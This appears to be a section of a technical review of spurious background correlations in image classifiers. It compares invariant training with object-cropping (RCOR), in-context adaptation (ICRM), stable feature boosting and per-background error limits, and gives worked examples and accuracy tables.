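A simplified version of an example from Ahuja and colleagues shows why the first assumption matters. One feature describes the animal and always equals the label, and another describes the background and usually matches the label. Both are 0 or 1. A rule doubles the animal feature, adds the background feature, and answers 1 if the total exceeds 1.5. It is right for all four combinations of the features, so adding more training environments with these values would not reveal that it uses the background. But if the background feature is 5 in a new place, the rule answers 1 for every animal. Wildlife cameras pose a similar problem. People labelled the animals in Beery and colleagues'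 pictures, yet the network's error rate more than doubled at new cameras.

The second assumption often fails for large networks, because they can fit the training data in many ways and training tends to find the simplest. In one of the dialogue's examples, the label is a million times its cause, and an effect of the label is at least a million times the label. Predicting the label from its cause therefore takes much larger weights than predicting it from the effect, so training that is biased towards small weights will produce a rule based on the effect. Arjovsky and colleagues think comparing environments could help here, even though the labels are stable. If the network is too small to fit the labels, however, the dialogue recommends relaxing the invariance penalty and falling back on ERM.

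Eric accepts that ERM alone would need data from "lots of environments" to reach invariance. Captioned web images come much closer to this than images from ten wildlife cameras do. But caption writers often saw the animal themselves, so their captions need not depend on the pixels in the stable way that Eric's argument requires.

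## What has been proposed in place of full invariance?

When the background fits the animal only 10% of the time, a classifier can do better than the invariant classifier's 90%. An ambiguous animal on grass is then a camel nine times out of ten, so a classifier that used this fact would score 98%. Ignoring the background gives the best accuracy only when the background fits exactly half the time.

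Several researchers have proposed alternatives to full invariance. Yao and colleagues organise their survey around models that adapt to their circumstances, and treat invariant training as the opposite approach.

### Combining the object with the whole picture

Janouskova and colleagues want a classifier that does about as well as the better of two others, one that sees only the object and one that sees the whole picture. Their method, RCOR, needs no extra training and works as follows:

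1. A detector draws boxes around the things in a picture without naming them. It gives each box k an objectness score wₖ, which tends to be high if the box holds one complete, prominent object.
2. A classifier labels the contents of each box, with confidence pₖ, and the whole picture, with confidence p_full. The method keeps the box with the highest wₖ · pₖ.
3. The method returns that box's label if wₖ · pₖ > w₁ · p_full, where w₁ is the highest objectness score in the picture. Otherwise it returns the label for the whole picture.

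In one example, CLIP labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but labelled the whole picture "car" with 80%. In another, it labelled the crop "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89%. The rule picked the right answer both times.

The table gives accuracies in per cent for ConvNeXt, a network about the size of ResNet-50, and for SigLIP 2. Hard ImageNet has 15 classes that are strongly associated with their backgrounds. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers got them wrong, and ObjectNet shows household objects in deliberately varied positions and rooms.

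| Test pictures | ConvNeXt, whole | Crop | Combined | SigLIP 2, whole | Crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 | 74.4 | 57.3 | 73.1 |
| CounterAnimal, easy | 87.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 92.6 |
| CounterAnimal, hard | 71.6 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 | 60.9 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
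| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 64.0 |

The combination mostly meets its aim, and with SigLIP 2 it beats both of its parts on every set except Hard ImageNet. Some of the gain probably comes from averaging out mistakes, as Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge. Some comes from enlarging the object. Cropping each picture to its centre, which is standard practice, was alone enough to bring ConvNeXt to 76.7% on the hard CounterAnimal pictures and 37.5% on ObjectNet, within about a point of the full method. The centre crop was far behind only on ImageNet-A, at 13.8%.

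The method's weakness is that high confidence in the wrong object can decide the answer. Suppose a farmer stands beside a cow, and the classifier labels the whole picture "cow" with a confidence of 0.75. If the highest objectness score is 0.6, the whole picture scores 0.45 (0.75 × 0.6). A box around the farmer's hat, with a confidence of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.5, scores 0.475, so the method outputs "hat". The detector can't prevent this, because it has no information about which object the label refers to. On Hard ImageNet, the accuracy of one version of the method rose from 79.2% to 85.5% when the researchers used the correct label to find the object.

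A misleading background can also determine the prediction. No box has a higher objectness than w₁, and no confidence exceeds 1, so wₖ · pₖ can never be greater than w₁. A classifier that is certain enough about the whole picture will therefore always override the crop, however clear the object is. Something like this happened on Spawrious, whose test set breaks the link between dog breeds and landscapes. A ConvNeXt trained on whole pictures scored 37.9%, one trained on crops scored 94.3%, and the combination scored 83.0%.

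Cropping out the background can lower accuracy when the background helps identify the object. Fungus species, for example, grow in particular habitats, and on a dataset of fungi, accuracy was 47.6% on whole pictures, 45.0% on crops and 48.2% with the two combined. In a separate experiment, Janouskova and colleagues took the context from a written record of the habitat instead of from pixels, which raised a crop classifier's accuracy from 44.0% to 48.2%. A developer can inspect or leave out such a record much more easily than background information that a network has learned as part of its features.

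The accuracy of the largest supervised network the researchers tested fell from 90.1% to 89.3% on ImageNet and barely changed on the hard CounterAnimal pictures. They blame the detector's mistakes for this too.

### Adapting to the current environment

A wildlife camera takes thousands of pictures in one place, and a classifier that labels each one separately ignores what the others show about that place. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) proposes using earlier pictures from the same environment to help classify a new one. The paper calls these earlier pictures "context", and does not use the word for the background of a picture. Lopez-Paz worked on both this method and IRM.

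Their method, in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), borrows from language models, which adjust to whatever text comes before the next word. At each training step, it chooses one environment at random and draws a sequence of pictures x₁ to x_t from it. The network h predicts every label from the picture itself and the pictures before it, but never sees the earlier labels. Training is then the problem

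minimise over h: Σⱼ ℓ( h(xⱼ; x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), yⱼ )

averaged over many such sequences. In a new environment, pictures arrive one at a time, and the network uses all the earlier ones to label the next. Its weights stay fixed.

IRM is designed to find one predictor that suits every environment, whereas ICRM is designed to find the best predictor for the current one. Gupta and colleagues proved that, as the number of earlier pictures grows, ICRM's expected loss in the training environments approaches that of a model that is given each picture's environment. The benefit depends on how much the environments differ. In the two-country example, knowing the country would lower a landscape-only classifier's average loss from 0.423 to 0.413.

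The proof assumes that unlabelled pictures reveal what is different about an environment. If two packing houses had the same fruit and belts but one had stricter inspectors, they would produce identical pictures with different labels, and no number of earlier pictures could help a classifier work out which house's labels to predict.

The guarantee is narrower for new environments. It assumes that the features of each class follow a bell curve whose average and spread depend on the environment. Unlabelled pictures can show two clusters of animals but not which cluster is the cows, so the network has to work that out by comparing the new environment with the training environments. Gupta and colleagues proved that good predictions are possible if the new environment is closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its labels swapped. An environment where the strongest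 clue has reversed may well fail this condition.

The table gives average accuracy in environments held out from training, in per cent.

| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | ICRM, no earlier pictures | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | Writer | 79.3 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Rotated MNIST (digits) | Angle | 94.2 | 93.6 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue) | Hospital | 68.6 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
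| Tiny ImageNet-C (damaged photographs) | Kind of damage | 31.8 | 38.3 | 39.2 | 39.2 |

The handwriting result is good evidence that the model adapts to the writer. Giving the model 25 characters by the same person raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and more characters added little. Accuracy for the hardest writer rose from 59.8% to 70.6% with 100 characters.

The largest gain over ERM is on Camelyon17, but it can't come from adaptation, because it appears before the network has seen any earlier pictures. Mixing the hospitals together in the training sequences also made no real difference. Gupta and colleagues think training on sequences produced better features. The baseline may also have been weak. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) reached 90.2% on Camelyon17 with ordinary ERM, using a different network, a lower learning rate and a single pass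 through the data. They found that this tuning added about 20 points.

When there are no earlier pictures, ICRM should in theory behave like ERM, including any reliance on the background that ERM has learned. It therefore offers little protection against that reliance for the first pictures from a newly installed camera. If someone moves the camera, its earlier pictures will show the wrong place. None of the four datasets tests whether ICRM can handle new scenery behind an object. Gupta and colleagues also warn that such models might adapt towards "toxic spurious correlations" that predict well in certain environments.

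### Recalibrating unstable features

A simple form of recalibration is to estimate, from a new camera's clear pictures, how often the background fits the animal. Eastwood and colleagues have a more general method, stable feature boosting, which also needs no labels from the new place. It divides the network's features into stable and unstable ones, keeps the rule for the stable ones fixed, and relearns the rule for the unstable ones in each new environment.

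Suppose that half the animals in a new region are cows and half are camels, all so far away that their shape identifies them only 75% of the time. Shape is the stable feature, and the predictor based on it gives "cow" a probability of either 0.75 or 0.25. These probabilities stand in for the missing labels and are called pseudo-labels. Landscape is the unstable feature, and the developer doesn't know that only 10% of the animals on grass in this region are cows.

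The method first averages the pseudo-labels over all the pictures with grass. Call this average r. It is a diluted version of the right answer, because the shape predictor is often unsure or wrong. The correction is

P(cow | grass) = (r + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

where ε₁ is the average probability of "cow" that the predictor gives to real cows, and ε₀ is the average probability of "camel" that it gives to real camels. Here both are 0.75 · 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.25 = 0.625. The average r is 0.1 · 0.625 + 0.9 · 0.375 = 0.40, and the formula gives 0.025 / 0.25 = 0.10, the correct figure. The developer can estimate ε₀ and ε₁ without labels if the predictor is calibrated, meaning that 75% of the animals to which it gives a 75% chance of being cows really are cows.

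The last step multiplies the odds. Shape may favour a cow by 3 to 1, but grass now favours a camel by 9 to 1, so the probability of a cow is 25%. By using the landscape correctly, the classifier gets 90% of the animals right instead of 75%. If cows and camels were not equally common, the method would also divide by the overall odds of a cow.

The correction requires the stable and unstable features to be independent among pictures with the same label in the same environment. In the example, a cow must be as recognizable by its shape on grass as on sand. If tall grass hides the legs, the shape predictor will be less accurate on grass, and the averages used in the formula will be wrong there.

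Eastwood and colleagues give an example where the method cannot work. Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one place the label is 1 only if both features are 1, and in another only if the first is 1 and the second is 0. Unlabelled data from the two places look the same, and the first feature has the same relation to the label in both, but the second feature's relation to the label is reversed.

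The researchers tested the method on Colored MNIST, where shape is independent of colour among digits with the same label. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The "self-training" column gives results for a network trained with IRM and then trained further in the new environment, using its own predictions as labels, without the correction.

| How often colour gives the right label | ERM | IRM | IRM with self-training | Stable feature boosting |
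|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5 | 70.3 | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 69.2 |
| 10% | 16.4 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 88.7 |

The method does about as well as ERM where colour predicts the label well, scores 19 points higher than IRM where that relationship is reversed, and loses almost nothing where colour is unrelated to the label. Plain self-training does nearly as well in the first two cases but hurts performance in the third. As in the earlier work on Colored MNIST, the researchers used test images to choose settings.

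Gains were smaller on real images. On PACS, adaptation added 2 to 3 points in each of the four styles, although there was no reason to expect the features to be independent. On Camelyon17, it made no real difference. Eastwood and colleagues expect the method to help only where enforcing stability already helps, and on Camelyon17 a well-tuned ERM network did as well as IRM.

A more serious weakness is that the method needs to be given a stable predictor. The researchers trained theirs with IRM, which can't reject the landscape if it is an equally reliable cue in every training country. The pseudo-labels would then depend partly on the landscape. In a region where cows stand on sand, the method could learn to reinterpret the animals' features to agree with the landscape.

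*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) aims to erase the associations between objects and backgrounds that a trained model has learned, because large vision-language models may report an object based on its usual surroundings when the evidence for the object itself is absent, ambiguous or contradictory. This seems reasonable if the main problem is hallucinated objects. When an object is present but blurred, however, it would also discard the background information that recalibration is meant to preserve.

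### Setting a limit for each background

Some developers may not care how a model uses the background, as long as it makes few enough mistakes in the places that matter. They could set a graded tolerance:

error rate on background b ≤ t(b), for every background b on a list

where the limit t(b) is strict for backgrounds that are common in the intended use and looser for implausible ones. Group robustness uses the same limit for every group. The objection that Liao and colleagues make to random backgrounds is also a reason to vary it, although they do not set limits themselves.

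A developer can choose the limits by setting a total miss rate and dividing it among the scenes. For example, the developer of a cattle-monitoring system might accept missing 3% of all cows and allow each of three scenes to contribute a third of this, or 1% of all cows. The last two columns add a judgment about harm.

| Scene | Share of cows | Limit from the share alone | Harm of a miss | Limit with harm included |
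|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 90% | 1.1% | 1 | 1.1% |
| Farmyard | 9% | 11% | 1 | 11% |
| Road | 1% | 100% | 50 | 2% |

If the requirement covers only plausible backgrounds, a system could miss every cow on a road and still meet it. The rarity of a background justifies tolerating mistakes only when those mistakes do little harm, which is the same condition that the break-even calculation gave for the invariant classifier.

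The seal detector missed nearly a third of the seals on beaches, so it would have failed a 10% limit on missed seals there, no matter how well it did in offices and deserts.

It is hard to judge how plausible a background is. Semantic distance, which Liao and colleagues measure through keywords that appear together, is only a rough guide. For one picture of a fish, the keywords were "painting", "water" and "tree". Many of the backgrounds that matched these words most closely were not very plausible for a fish, and a search that also used related keywords found a better range. Where they exist, records from the place where the classifier will be used, such as a month of pictures from the cameras there, would be a better source.

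Strict limits also take many pictures to check. If a model makes no mistakes on n independent pictures, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Confirming the 1.1% limit for pasture therefore takes about 270 pictures without a miss, and the 2% limit for roads takes 150. Photographs of cows on roads are scarce, so the developer might have to paste cows onto roads, which brings in the problems of edited pictures. The limits also hold only for the use they were written for, and they don't protect against an opponent who picks an implausible backdrop.

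### What a tester has to know

The requirements differ most in the information they need, as the table shows. All also need correctly labeled test pictures, except strict output invariance, which concerns only whether the classifier's answer changes.

| Requirement | What the tester has to know or supply |
|---|---|
| The same answer on every background | The outline of the object, and a set of backgrounds to try |
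| Object and whole picture combined | Which object the label refers to, and pictures where the background helps as well as ones where it misleads |
| Adaptation to the environment | Which pictures come from the same place, and the order in which they arrive |
| Recalibrated unstable features | Which pictures come from the same place, and reasons to believe that the stable features are stable and independent of the others given the label |
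| A limit for each background | Which scenes occur in the intended use, how often, and how harmful a mistake would be in each |

Changing the background of a single picture is not a complete test of a model such as ICRM, which adapts to the pictures it has already been shown. Showing it a hundred cows on grass and then one on sand tests how it handles an exception, while putting all the cows on sand tests whether it adapts to a new setting. The model may give different answers to the same final picture in the two tests, and both may be the best available given the earlier pictures.

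Adaptation and recalibration, like IRM, do not require anyone to name the misleading feature, but a limit for each background protects only against backgrounds that someone thought to list. Testers do not know in advance all the biases a model has learned, so *SPELUNKA* (2026) searches vision-language models for unexpected associations without a specified classification task. It could suggest scenes to add to the list.

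Tests of current vision-language models tend to measure robustness by group. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluates 194 public models from 16 families this way. One of its datasets is UrbanCars, in which both the background and a nearby object are misleading clues to the type of car. Ignoring context improves a model's worst-group accuracy on such data, so this measure can't show whether the model uses context well where context is reliable. A fair comparison of the proposals needs both data where context misleads and data where it is reliable. Of Janouskova and colleagues' three options, cropping to the object was the best on the dogs in Spawrious but the worst on the fungi.
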